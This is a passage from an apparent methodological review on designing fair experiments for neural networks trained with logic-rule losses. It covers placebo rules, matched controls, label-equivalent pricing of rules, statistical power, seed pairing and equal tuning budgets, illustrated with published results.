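Syed also replaced the important facts with false ones. This did no detectable harm when the graph only supplied bonuses. With the mask, the false graph blocked about 82% of the key pickups and door openings that the agent needed. A false-rule arm may therefore exaggerate the value of true rules more when the system cannot disregard the false ones. A rule loss with a small λ is more like the bonuses, and a layer that enforces the rules is more like the mask.

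Syed's result may differ from Fu and colleagues' because of the amount of knowledge involved. Syed's agent needed three facts that it would otherwise have had to discover, while a language model had to process millions of entries and had already learned many of the facts.

### Measuring what the placebo contains

O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, published in September, provides a good model for designing placebo arms, although the experiment tested text in a prompt and not training. A system added a block of text from a knowledge base to each question before a language model answered it. O'Hare altered the block in four ways, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 5. The last column shows how many of the expected names appeared in the block:

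| Block added to the question | Gain over no block | Share of expected names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct block | +0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correct block with its sentences shuffled | +0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correct block with its main names masked | +0.75 | 0.18 |
| Block meant for another question | +0.63 | 0.29 |
| Random sections of the same total length | +0.60 | 0.17 |

Every block was significantly better than no block. The correct block beat the one for another question by only 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.45. Most of the benefit therefore seems not to depend on the block's content, but the interval includes a content effect of nearly half a point. As O'Hare notes, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the arms are equal.

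The last column shows that even the irrelevant blocks contained some of the expected names by chance, which makes the correct block look less useful than it is. The equivalent measurement for a rule loss is the number of placebo rules that remain true.

An earlier version of O'Hare's experiment limited answer length so tightly that 36–50% of the answers in the altered and correct-block arms came back empty. The system also hadn't stored the blocks, so nobody could check afterwards what they contained. The new version stored every block and lost at most 5.4% of the answers. The equivalent for placebo rules is to publish the scrambled rules.

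### Using more than one scramble

A scrambled set of rules is a random draw, so some sets can give higher accuracy than others by chance. Suppose five of these placebo sets give accuracies of 82.1%, 82.8%, 83.0%, 83.3% and 83.8%, and the true rules give 84%. The true rules beat the average placebo by one percentage point but the best placebo by only 0.2. A researcher who tried a single placebo set could have reported a gain of anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9 points.

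Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, faced this problem while studying how language models retrieve facts. They removed one component from a model's internal state and measured the damage to the model's later representation of the fact. For comparison, they made random changes of exactly the same length, as measured after numerical rounding. They reported the effect as the average damage from the real edit minus the average damage from the most harmful random edit.

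| Random edits used for comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original eight | 1,102.5 | −47.6 to 2,128.2 |
| Eight new ones | 1,376.1 | 184.6 to 2,292.5 |
| All sixteen | 1,102.5 | −50.3 to 2,127.8 |

The damage from the real edit was the same in every row. With only the eight new controls, the interval excluded zero, which would have counted as a success, but with all sixteen it included zero again. Wei and colleagues kept the original, inconclusive verdict and reported the other analyses beside it.

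Researchers who test placebo rules should decide in advance how many sets to draw and whether the true rules must outperform the average placebo set or the best one. They should then report the results for every set they draw.

### Logic losses still lack this test

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that scrambled the rules in a logic loss. The closest test of whether the rules' content matters with the semantic loss may be Becerra Merodio's, in which 48 rules unrelated to the attacker's label gave no protection against a backdoor.

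*Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis, 2026) reports a careful comparison without a placebo. The task was to classify land cover from images with many colour bands, and the rule was that each example should lie closer to a typical point for its own class than to those of other classes. The study compared a network without the rule, one trained with it, and the same trained network with the rule also applied at prediction time. Using the rule at both stages changed the F1 score by between −0.6 and +8.8 points across four datasets, and most of the benefit came from using it in training.

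This rule contains no information beyond the class labels, since it would be the same for crops, digits or traffic signs. Any benefit must therefore come from how the loss arranges the latent space, not from knowledge about land cover. The most useful control for Protopapadakis and colleagues' experiment would be another loss that groups examples by class.

*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, November 2026) is the closest match in design. It trained networks to carry out short programs, such as shifting the rows and columns of a grid. An extra loss pushed the internal representation to encode the correct state of the grid after each step. The control networks kept the extra heads used for this loss, but the correct states were replaced with random, shuffled, noisy or hashed ones (hashing turns each state into an arbitrary code).

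On larger grids with longer programs, the full system got 22.5% of answers exactly right and these controls got 3.4–5.2%. Gokul and Meher conclude that the targets must match the true states. But the full system also used rotary position encoding, a newer way of telling the network where each item is in a sequence, while the controls used the older absolute encoding. Separating the two changes gives a different picture:

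| Extra targets in training | Absolute encoding | Rotary encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% | 22.4% |
| Correct states | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Scrambled or corrupted states | 3.4–5.2% | Not tested |

With the same encoding, correct states did no better than scrambled ones on this test. Nearly all of the difference came from the encoding. When only the programs were longer, correct states raised accuracy slightly with rotary encoding, from 57.5% to 59.8%. That comparison has no scrambled-state arm, so it is unknown whether scrambled states would have done the same.

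## Comparing rules with more labels, more data and larger networks

Placebo rules test whether the content of the rules matters. Each addition that usually comes with a rule loss, such as shape labels or extra heads, also needs an arm that supplies it without the loss:

| Addition | Arm without the rule loss |
| --- | --- |
| Attribute labels | Attribute heads trained with ordinary cross-entropy on the same labels |
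| Extra heads or encoders | The same modules with λ = 0, or a plain network with as many weights |
| Negative examples | The same examples with ordinary labels |
| Unlabelled photographs | A standard semi-supervised method on the same photographs |
| Computation | Longer training without rules, up to the same total computing time |

**Attribute labels** matter most for traffic signs, because they can contain the same knowledge as the rules. Someone who knows that stop signs are octagonal can either write this as a rule or label every stop-sign photograph "octagonal" and train the shape head on those labels.

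In the earlier example, the semantic loss pushed the probability of "octagonal" up but that of the correct sign type down. Cross-entropy on both labels would push both probabilities up, with a slightly stronger effect on "octagonal" (a slope of −1.67 instead of −1.41). If the arm with attribute labels and λ = 0 does as well as the full system, the knowledge about shapes was useful but the rule loss was unnecessary.

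Extra heads usually add little capacity. A two-layer shape head with 256 hidden units would add about 130,000 weights to an ordinary ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. Some systems add much more. DeepCTRL, the method in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (2021), has separate encoders for the data and the rules, so a fair baseline would keep both and switch off the rule objective.

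When prior knowledge determines a network's connections, the control needs the same number of connections. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* compares the structure of such a network with that of a fully connected network that has the same number of nodes and the same median depth. It also compares it with 50 sparse networks, made by removing connections at random until they have as many as the knowledge-primed network. These networks could also serve as controls when comparing accuracy.

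**Negative examples** are inputs that break a rule, such as the images in which Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires turned on the red and green lights together. The control should train on the same images, with a label for each light.

**Unlabelled photographs** can help without any rules, as they did when Xu and colleagues used an entropy penalty in the digit experiment. Another control is pseudo-labelling, in which the network labels new photographs itself and trains on its most confident answers.

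**Computation** is easy to match. If the rule loss makes each training step take 1.5 times as long, the control network, trained without rules, should get 150 passes through the data for every 100 that the network with rules gets.

### Pricing a rule in labels

A gain in accuracy is hard to weigh against the work of writing rules. Converting it into a number of labels makes the comparison easier. A researcher trains networks on labelled sets of several sizes, with and without rules, and plots accuracy against the number of labels. The horizontal gap between the curves is the number of extra labels that the network without rules needs to reach the same accuracy. These figures are invented:

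| Photographs with sign-type labels | Plain network | Attribute heads, λ = 0 | Attribute heads and rule loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| 400 | 82% | 86% | 87% |
| 600 | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The network with rules reaches 90% with 600 labels, the network with attribute heads and no rule loss would reach it with about 800, and the plain network needs 1,000. The attributes therefore account for about 200 labels of the 400-label difference, and the rule loss for the other 200. A further curve for placebo rules would show how much of the rule loss's effect depends on the rules' content.

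This calculation leaves the shape labels out of the total, which is reasonable if they come from a table of sign types. If people had to add them by hand, the total should include them.

The number of extra labels the plain network needs to match the full system depends on the accuracy level at which they are compared. With 200 labels, the full system leads by 7 points, and the plain network would need about 250 more labels to catch up. With 2,000 labels, the full system leads by only one point, but the plain network would need about 1,000 more labels, because each extra label helps so little. The estimate at 2,000 labels is also less certain. An error of half a point in the full system's accuracy would put it anywhere between 500 and 1,500 labels, compared with 350 to 567 at 90% accuracy. A paper that reports such an estimate should therefore give the accuracy level and a range.

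How long it takes to produce 400 labels depends on the task. A person could label 400 traffic signs in about 67 minutes at ten seconds each, which is probably less time than it takes to write and check a set of rules. Labeling 400 medical scans would take a specialist about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

*Predicting Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex Clades Using Knowledge-Based Bayesian Networks* used this kind of design to test models that classify tuberculosis strains. It measured performance at nine training-set sizes on the same test sets. In its smaller follow-up tests, the model with expert rules did at least as well as the one without them at every size. The models were Bayesian networks, but the same procedure can be applied directly to neural networks trained with a rule loss.

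The number of extra labels that would help as much as a rule can depend on the outcome measured. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage propose measuring the value of prior knowledge by robustness outside the training distribution as well as accuracy within it. A rule that is worth 400 labels on ordinary photographs might be worth far more in fog, or might not help there at all.

The gains from individual rules don't simply add up either. In *Graph neural networks and belief rule base collaborative modeling*, a system for diagnosing faults in fuel cells improved as the number of expert-supplied rules rose from 10 to 100, but each further batch helped less. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what a rule adds over every order in which the rules could be introduced. *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning* (2020) applied it to pieces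 of knowledge in image classification. Suppose accuracy is 80% with no rules, 84% with rule A, 83% with rule B and 85% with both. Rule A adds 4 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 3 points. Rule B adds 3 or 1, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the total gain of 5 points, although the rules partly replace each other.

### Rules from experts and rules mined from the data

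A rule from an outside expert can add information that the training set lacks. If the labelled photographs include only three stop signs, the network has little evidence that every stop sign is octagonal, but a traffic engineer knows that they all are. This is the usual argument for using rules when labels are scarce, and *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* also makes it.

Some systems instead use a program to find rules in the training set, then add those rules to the loss. These rules contain no new facts about signs. They only give more weight to patterns already present in the labeled data, some of which may be accidental. If all 50 stop signs in the training set stand in front of buildings, the program may find the rule "stop sign implies buildings", and the rule loss will then strengthen the kind of shortcut that rules are supposed to prevent.

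Mined rules can still improve a network, because a program that prefers short rules adds an assumption that ordinary training lacks, and because a researcher can apply the rules to unlabelled photographs. A fair test would compare the rules with other ways to get more out of the same data, such as pseudo-labelling or stronger regularisation. If the program mined its rules from 5,000 additional labelled photographs, the control network should train on those photographs too.

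The label curves should differ between expert and mined rules. An expert's rules are as accurate with 100 labels as with 10,000, but mined rules are least reliable when the training set is small, which is when accurate rules would help the network most.

Rules that a language model writes from a description of the task, as in the experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, count as outside knowledge because the language model isn't given the training examples. They also take much less of an expert's time, which may change how the expense of rules compares with that of more labels, more data or a larger network.

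### What happens with more data

Rules usually help less as the amount of labelled data grows. Buleshnyi and colleagues found this for a solver that corrected invalid answers. *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on three real datasets, a rule loss improved results most when training data was limited.

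Wang, He and colleagues (2023) explain this mathematically in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*. A network's error on new data comes partly from the generalisation gap, which is the difference between its error on the training data and on new data, and partly from the lowest error that training would reach with unlimited data. A rule loss can narrow the gap by steering training away from networks that break the rules. But it also introduces a bias, since the network that minimises the combined loss may not be the most accurate one.

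They define the error as one minus the average probability of the correct label, and the violation V as the average probability of labels that the rule forbids. With unlimited data, the error satisfies:

**lowest error ≤ error with the rule loss ≤ lowest error + λ(V₀ − V_min)**

Here V₀ is the violation of the most accurate network, and V_min is the lowest violation any network of the same design can reach. If λ = 0.5, V₀ = 0.04 and V_min = 0.01, the rule loss can raise the error by at most 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

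The bias disappears if the most accurate network also breaks the rule as little as possible. This is nearly true when the rule has few exceptions and the network is flexible enough to fit the data well. However, Wang and colleagues proved that the maximum bias can occur even with a rule that is always true, if the network is too limited to reach its best accuracy while obeying the rule.

More labels shrink the generalisation gap in any case, so there is less for the rule loss to gain, but they don't remove the bias. Suppose the rule loss narrows the gap by 0.6/√m, where m is the number of labels, and the bias is 0.015:

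| Labels | Benefit from a narrower gap | Bias | Net effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.0 points | 1.5 points | +4.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | −0.9 points |

A λ that works well with 100 labels could therefore do harm with 10,000, so a researcher who plots label curves should choose λ again for each number of labels.

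The theory also shows why unlabelled photographs are useful. A large set of them is a more reliable way to identify networks that break the rules than a few labelled photographs.

The proof guarantees only that the violation is at most V_min + 1/λ. With V_min = 0.01, this bound is 0.11 for λ = 10 but 1.01 for λ = 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof therefore guarantees a narrower gap only for rather large weights, where the possible bias is also largest. Many experiments use weights of 1 or less, so their gains need another explanation or a tighter proof.

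Prior knowledge doesn't always help when data is scarce. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested physical principles in models that predict building temperatures. With only seven days of training data, a model structure based on physics did worse than its baseline, and a physics-based loss made predictions worse in most cases. The paper's suggested explanation for the first result is that the structure forced the model to learn temperature changes, which was harder with so little data. These constraints were physical, not logical, but the results show why an experimenter should measure performance across the full range of training-set sizes instead of assuming how it changes.

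Xu, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Worth of knowledge in deep learning*, also measured how the value of knowledge varies with the amount of data and the range over which a model makes predictions. They found that knowledge and data can substitute for each other, but can also depend on or reinforce each other. Expressing the value of rules as a single number of extra labels works well when rules substitute for data, but poorly if the rules become useful only once the network has enough data to recognise shapes.

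### What happens with larger networks

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, criticise the common practice of testing rules on only two or three networks. They trained networks of many sizes, with several seeds each, on three tasks. One was to recognise handwritten digits. The others were to label images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with both specific and general classes, under rules such as "a dog is an animal". They compared a network without rules to three ways of using them:

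- a semantic loss during training
- a layer that enforces the rules at prediction time only
- a layer that enforces the rules in both training and prediction.

An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The two methods with a layer clearly beat both the network without rules and the one with the semantic loss at every network size. The gains shrank as the networks grew, but levelled off above zero.

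This lasting gain is mainly evidence for using rules at prediction time. A layer added after training removes the combinations of labels that the rules forbid. If the network's most probable combination is correct and obeys the rules, it remains the most probable, so the layer can't make a fully correct answer wrong, whereas training with a rule loss might.

The digit task also shows that a gain can come from the choice of baseline. The network without rules had ten separate yes-or-no outputs, and the rule was that exactly one must be true. An ordinary digit classifier uses a softmax, which makes the ten probabilities add up to one, and picks the largest. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to enforcing the rule in both training and prediction. So the method that uses the rule most fully on this task is the standard classifier, and its gain is measured against a baseline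 that few people would choose. For the same reason, a sign classifier with a softmax over its 43 types doesn't need a separate rule that each sign has exactly one type.

Comparing networks early in training can also overstate the value of training with rules. The network that used the layer throughout learned faster than the one that used it only for predictions, but the difference was largest in the first epochs (passes through the data) and then became much smaller.

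Plotting accuracy against network size also shows how many weights the rules can replace. If a network with 2 million weights trained with rules is as accurate as one with 3 million weights trained without them, the rules reduce the number of weights needed by a third. The rules added no significant computing time in these experiments, though the calculations can become intractable for more complicated rules.

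These results don't cover the most favourable case for a rule loss, because every training image had all its labels. A semantic loss can help most when many images have no labels.

### A semantic loss on 18 tasks

In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues published one of the broadest recent tests of the semantic loss, as part of their study of rules written by language models. They trained each network with and without the loss on 18 tasks, using five seeds and setting λ to 1 throughout. Both versions had the same backbone and the same kind of classifier, which removes several of the confounders above.

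When the generated rules were logically equivalent to the experts', the semantic loss changed the F1 score by between 0.00 and 0.02 on average, depending on which language model wrote them. These are some of the results with the experts' own rules:

| Task | F1 without the loss | F1 with the loss | Outputs that obey the rules, without | Outputs that obey the rules, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
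| Sudoku from images | 0.74 | 0.85 | 11% | 23% |
| Ranking types of sushi | 0.16 | 0.18 | 6% | 88% |
| Road scenes (ROAD-R) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 65% | 81% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 63% | 70% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 94% | 99% |
| Adding two digits | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99% | 99% |

The loss improved compliance with the rules more than it improved accuracy. The experts' rules raised F1 by an average of about 0.008 across all 18 tasks, or about 0.002 excluding sudoku.

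The sudoku gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, depending on who wrote the rules. It is uncertain because, without the loss, the score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, almost as large as the gain. The three sets of rules were logically equivalent, so the semantic loss should be identical for all three, and their content can't explain the difference between 0.11 and 0.15. On the sushi task, four equivalent sets of rules raised F1 by 0.02, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, a spread several times larger than the average effect of the loss.

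Rules that were too strict usually did more harm than rules that were too loose. For a task with coloured shapes, the small language model Qwen3-8B wrote rules that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations. Training with these rules lowered F1 by 0.05 and the share of outputs that obeyed the true rules by 23 percentage points. Loose rules probably did less harm because the network still learned from the labels to avoid most invalid answers.

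The study didn't test scrambled rules or tune λ for each task. A better λ might produce larger gains, though the network already obeyed the rules on some tasks, which left almost nothing to improve there.

### Why tight constraints help most

A constraint is tight if it allows only a small share of the possible outputs. The rule "stop sign implies octagonal" allows three of the four combinations. A 4-by-4 sudoku has 16 cells with four possible digits each, which makes about 4.3 billion grids, and only 288 of them, or about one in 15 million, are valid.

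Sudoku rules can give training a much more specific signal than the stop-sign rule. If a network is sure of 15 cells in a 4×4 sudoku, only one digit can fit in the last cell, and the gradient pushes the network's prediction towards that digit. If a sign classifier is sure that a sign isn't octagonal, the stop-sign rule excludes only one type of sign and leaves 42 possible types.

The theory by Wang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. A rule loss narrows the generalisation gap more when fewer networks can satisfy the rule, because training then has fewer to choose from. They analyse a linear classifier with a rule that excludes one label for every input. With ten labels, even under the most favourable conditions, the rule lowers their bound on the gap by only 2.6%. Since the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, about 5% more labelled data would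 lower it by the same amount. With three labels, excluding one lowers the bound by 9%, equivalent to about 21% more data.

*On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence from networks that learn to recognise digits only from rules about them. If two digits add up to 8, nine pairs are possible. If the first image closely resembles an image from another pair whose digits add up to 2, its digit must be 0, 1 or 2, and only three of the nine pairs remain. Removing combinations this way raised accuracy on all 16 benchmarks, by up to 53%. The networks had no labels for the individual digits, so tightness (how few combinations a rule allows) probably matters more there than when a rule loss supplements complete labels.

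Rules that allow fewer labels can need more unlabelled data. Under one bound by Wang and colleagues, a rule that allows one label out of ten needs about 2.8 times as many examples as a rule that allows five out of ten to estimate violations equally well.

A tight rule also doesn't help if the network already obeys it. For two digits and their sum, only one combination in 19 is valid, but the network in the October 2026 study obeyed that rule 99% of the time without a rule loss, and adding the loss didn't change its accuracy. Before training with rules, an experimenter can check both conditions with little effort by counting the valid combinations and measuring how often the λ = 0 network breaks the rules.

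Even when both conditions hold, the gain can be small. The sushi network rarely produced a valid ranking without the loss and usually did with it, but its F1 score rose by only 0.02 with the experts' rules. The rules required a valid ranking but contained no information about which sushi a person prefers.

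## How many runs and how much tuning a fair test needs

Many reported gains from training with rules are only one or two percentage points. Two runs of the same method with different seeds can differ by more than that, so if each method is run only once, a gain that seems to come from the rules may be due to luck. This can happen with a rule for judging the sentiment of film reviews.

### The "A but B" rule

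*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to classify sentences as positive or negative, using the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. Under this rule, "The acting is good, but the plot is a mess" is negative.

They used the rule in two ways. The first, called projection, adjusts the network's answer at prediction time:

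**adjusted probability of a label ∝ network's probability × exp(−6 × (1 − truth of the rule for that label))**

Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.7 for "positive", but gives B on its own only 0.2. In the fuzzy logic that Hu and colleagues chose, the rule has a truth value of 0.6 if the label is "positive" and 0.9 if it is "negative". Projection multiplies the probability of "positive", 0.7, by 0.091 and the probability of "negative", 0.3, by 0.549. After rescaling, "positive" has a probability of 0.28, so the answer changes to "negative".

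In the second way, called distillation, the network learns during training both to predict the correct labels and to imitate its own projected answers. The imitation term serves as a rule loss, and its weight rises from zero as training goes on.

Hu and colleagues reported that distillation raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.8%, a gain of about 29 sentences in a test set of 1,821. Two years later, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, ran the published code with the same settings and 100 different seeds:

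| Use of the rule | Accuracy reported in 2016 | Average of 100 seeds | Average on "A but B" sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Prediction only | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Training and prediction | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

On average, training with the rule gained 0.3 points, about a fifth of the original figure. Applying the rule at prediction time (projection) gained 1.1 points. Projection corrected about 20 of the roughly 210 "A but B" sentences in the test set, which accounts for its whole gain. Training with the rule corrected about four. When projection was already used, adding training with the rule improved overall accuracy by almost nothing and slightly lowered accuracy on the "A but B" sentences.

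Krishna and colleagues also measured how much projection changed the network's answers on these sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a network had learned the rule, projection would change its answers little. The average divergence was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the one trained with the rule, so, judging by its answers, the rule had hardly changed what the network learned.

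A third network had no rule but used ELMo, a set of pretrained word embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence. Its divergence was 0.13, so its answers were much closer to obeying the rule. In this comparison all the networks trained on labels for whole sentences only, which lowered the baseline:

| Network | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on "A but B" sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.98% | 78.69% |
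| Trained with the rule | 86.11% | 79.04% |
| ELMo, no rule | 88.89% | 86.51% |
| ELMo, rule at prediction time | 88.96% | 87.20% |

ELMo gained 2.9 points, and adding projection to it made no significant difference. The comparison is unequal in resources because ELMo had already learned from millions of sentences, but it shows that a network can pick up most of a rule from ordinary text.

The rule also has exceptions. When nine people rated each sentence and Krishna and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, projection lowered average accuracy.

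On a second dataset, of customer reviews, Hu and colleagues reported that training with the rule raised accuracy from 84.3% to 85.0%. Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020), in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, found a fall from 84.7% to 84.4%. Their 95% intervals extend more than a percentage point on either side of each figure, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

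Krishna and colleagues used the original settings in their 100-seed test, so the result doesn't rule out distillation. Better settings might produce a larger gain.

### Calculating the number of runs

The accuracy of the ordinary network, trained on whole sentences, ranged from 83.47% to 87.20% across the 100 seeds. In 100 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are typically about five standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.75 percentage points.

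The number of runs for a fair comparison depends on this spread and on the size of the gain:

**runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²**

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive in 5% of cases where no difference exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the experiment detects a gain of d four times out of five. For a gain of 0.3 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.5625 / 0.09, or about 98.

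| True gain | Runs per arm when s = 0.75 |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6 points | 4 |
| 1.0 point | 9 |
| 0.5 points | 35 |
| 0.3 points | 98 |
| 0.1 points | 880 |

If training with the rule really gained 1.6 points, a handful of runs would probably have been enough to detect it. Detecting a real gain of 0.3 points takes around 200 training runs across the two arms.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, their results are roughly normal, and both arms have the same known spread. The last assumption matters most with very few runs. A t-test, which allows for uncertainty about the spread, needs about five runs per arm instead of four to detect the 1.6-point gain.

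Bortolotti and colleagues found a sudoku gain of 0.11 with the semantic loss, using five runs per arm. By the same formula, detecting a gain of that size would take about 13 runs per arm if the standard deviation were 0.10.

A gain can also be detectable but too small to matter. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends asking how often one method would beat the other in a single pair of runs, and suggests 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. With a spread of 0.75 points, a method that is 0.3 points better wins about 61% of the time, and would need an advantage of about 0.7 points to reach 75%.

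### How much seeds matter depends on the system

The 0.75-point spread comes from one small network on one dataset. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three text tasks. When classifying the sentiment of financial news, the older statistical methods barely changed in accuracy from seed to seed, but BERT, a pretrained language model, averaged 88% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With that spread, detecting a 1.6-point gain would take about 260 runs per arm.

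Resampling the test set gave standard deviations about a tenth as large as changing the seed did, so the choice of test sentences can't explain the variation between seeds. Some runs probably failed to learn much. The formula is only a rough guide for a mixture of good and failed runs, which isn't normally distributed. A researcher should plot every run and never drop failures from one arm while keeping them in another.

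Studies differ in how large the variation between training runs is relative to the sampling error of the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation was roughly twice the sampling error. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained tens of thousands of image classifiers and found that the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was only 0.15 percentage points after long training. Nearly all of that came from the limited size of the test set. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were just 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

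Jordan found that this result does not hold when the test data differ from the training data. Networks that are equally good on ordinary photographs can differ in quality on the changed data. A test of robustness to fog may therefore need many more runs than a test of ordinary accuracy, and the researcher has to estimate the spread across runs separately for each measure.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, followed by a calculation like the one above. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the calculation gives 98 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the number actually needed is about 46 to 327. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes its own estimates, based on six runs, as accurate only to an order of magnitude. It is therefore sensible to plan for a larger spread than the pilot showed.

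### Sharing seeds and data splits

Running every arm with the same seeds allows a researcher to compare the arms seed by seed. If a seed helps or harms both arms alike, its effect cancels out in the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the two arms' results. When both arms have the same spread:

**runs per arm with pairing = runs per arm without pairing × (1 − ρ)**

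For the 0.3-point gain, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 98 runs to 49, and a correlation of 0.9 to about 10. Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation.

Neural networks may not benefit as much, because tiny differences grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store led to a substantially different trained network. A rule loss changes far more than one weight at the first step, so two runs with the same seed may soon have little in common. The researcher should measure ρ in the pilot rather than assume it is high.

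Sharing the data split is often more useful. Across the five tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, the choice of data caused more variance than any other source, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. For each seed, a researcher can draw a new random split into training and test photographs and use it for every arm. If the split accounts for two thirds of the variance and affects both arms equally, sharing it cuts the number of runs needed by two thirds.

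New splits also make the conclusion more general. With one fixed test set, 98 runs measure the average difference on those photographs precisely but give little evidence about others. Bouthillier and colleagues found that any number of runs that changed only the initial weights was at best about as informative as two fully independent repetitions of the experiment.

Pairing doesn't make up for having very few seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences and checks how often the average is at least as large as the real one. With three seeds there are only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. The test found no significant gains in any of Du's experiments because it couldn't have found any with so few seeds. Du expects the test to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds,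 but the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

### Giving every arm the same tuning

A network trained with rules has at least one more setting than an ordinary network, the rule weight λ. Researchers also tend to spend more time adjusting their own method than its baseline. Either can produce a gain that doesn't come from the rules.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings for the network with rules and reports the best test result. With a spread of 0.75 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.4 points above average. If the baseline had only one run, the rules would appear to add about 1.4 points, almost as much as the gain reported for the "A but B" rule.

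A fair procedure keeps tuning separate from the final comparison:

1. **Set one budget.** Every arm gets the same number of settings to try and the same number of seeds for each. The baseline can spend the trials that λ would have used on its learning rate or another form of regularisation.
2. **Choose on validation data.** The researcher picks each arm's settings, including λ, by their average result on photographs outside both the training and test sets. The placebo arm also gets to choose its own λ.
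3. **Start again with new seeds.** The researcher fixes the settings, trains every arm from the beginning and uses the test photographs once.

The third step matters because the winning setting probably had some luck in the validation runs. New runs remove that advantage.

A small validation set can make the choice of λ almost random. The sentiment dataset has 872 validation sentences, so at 87% accuracy the sampling error is about 1.1 points, and differences of a few tenths of a point between values of λ mean very little. Similarly good results across a broad range of λ values are more convincing than a good result at a single value.

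The measure used to choose λ should match the claim. Choosing λ by rule satisfaction alone would favor networks that satisfy the rules only vacuously. If the claim is that rules help when labels are scarce, the reported number of labels should include those used for validation, so a network with 100 training labels and 5,000 validation labels has used 5,100.

Tuning also adds variation, because repeating the search can lead to different settings. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, tuning caused about as much variance as the initial weights. Ideally, a researcher would repeat the entire search for every run, but 100 runs took 1,070 hours that way, compared with 21 hours with a single search. Most researchers will have to search once, randomise everything else, and report that the result depends on one search.

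### Fixing the main measure in advance

An experiment with rules can produce dozens of numbers, including task accuracy, concept accuracy, probe selectivity, leakage and accuracy under several attacks. If the rules had no effect, ten independent measures tested at the 5% level would still give at least one significant result 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The simplest protection is to choose one main measure for each claim before training the final networks. For a claim about the latent space, this could be the concept-specific effect of editing the representation. For a claim about robustness to small pixel changes, it could be the share of photographs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack. The researcher can still report the other measures as exploratory results.

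The plan should also include:

- the smallest gain that would matter
- the number of runs, and the treatment of failed ones
- the statistical test, with the training run as its unit
- the comparison that decides the claim, such as true rules against placebo rules.

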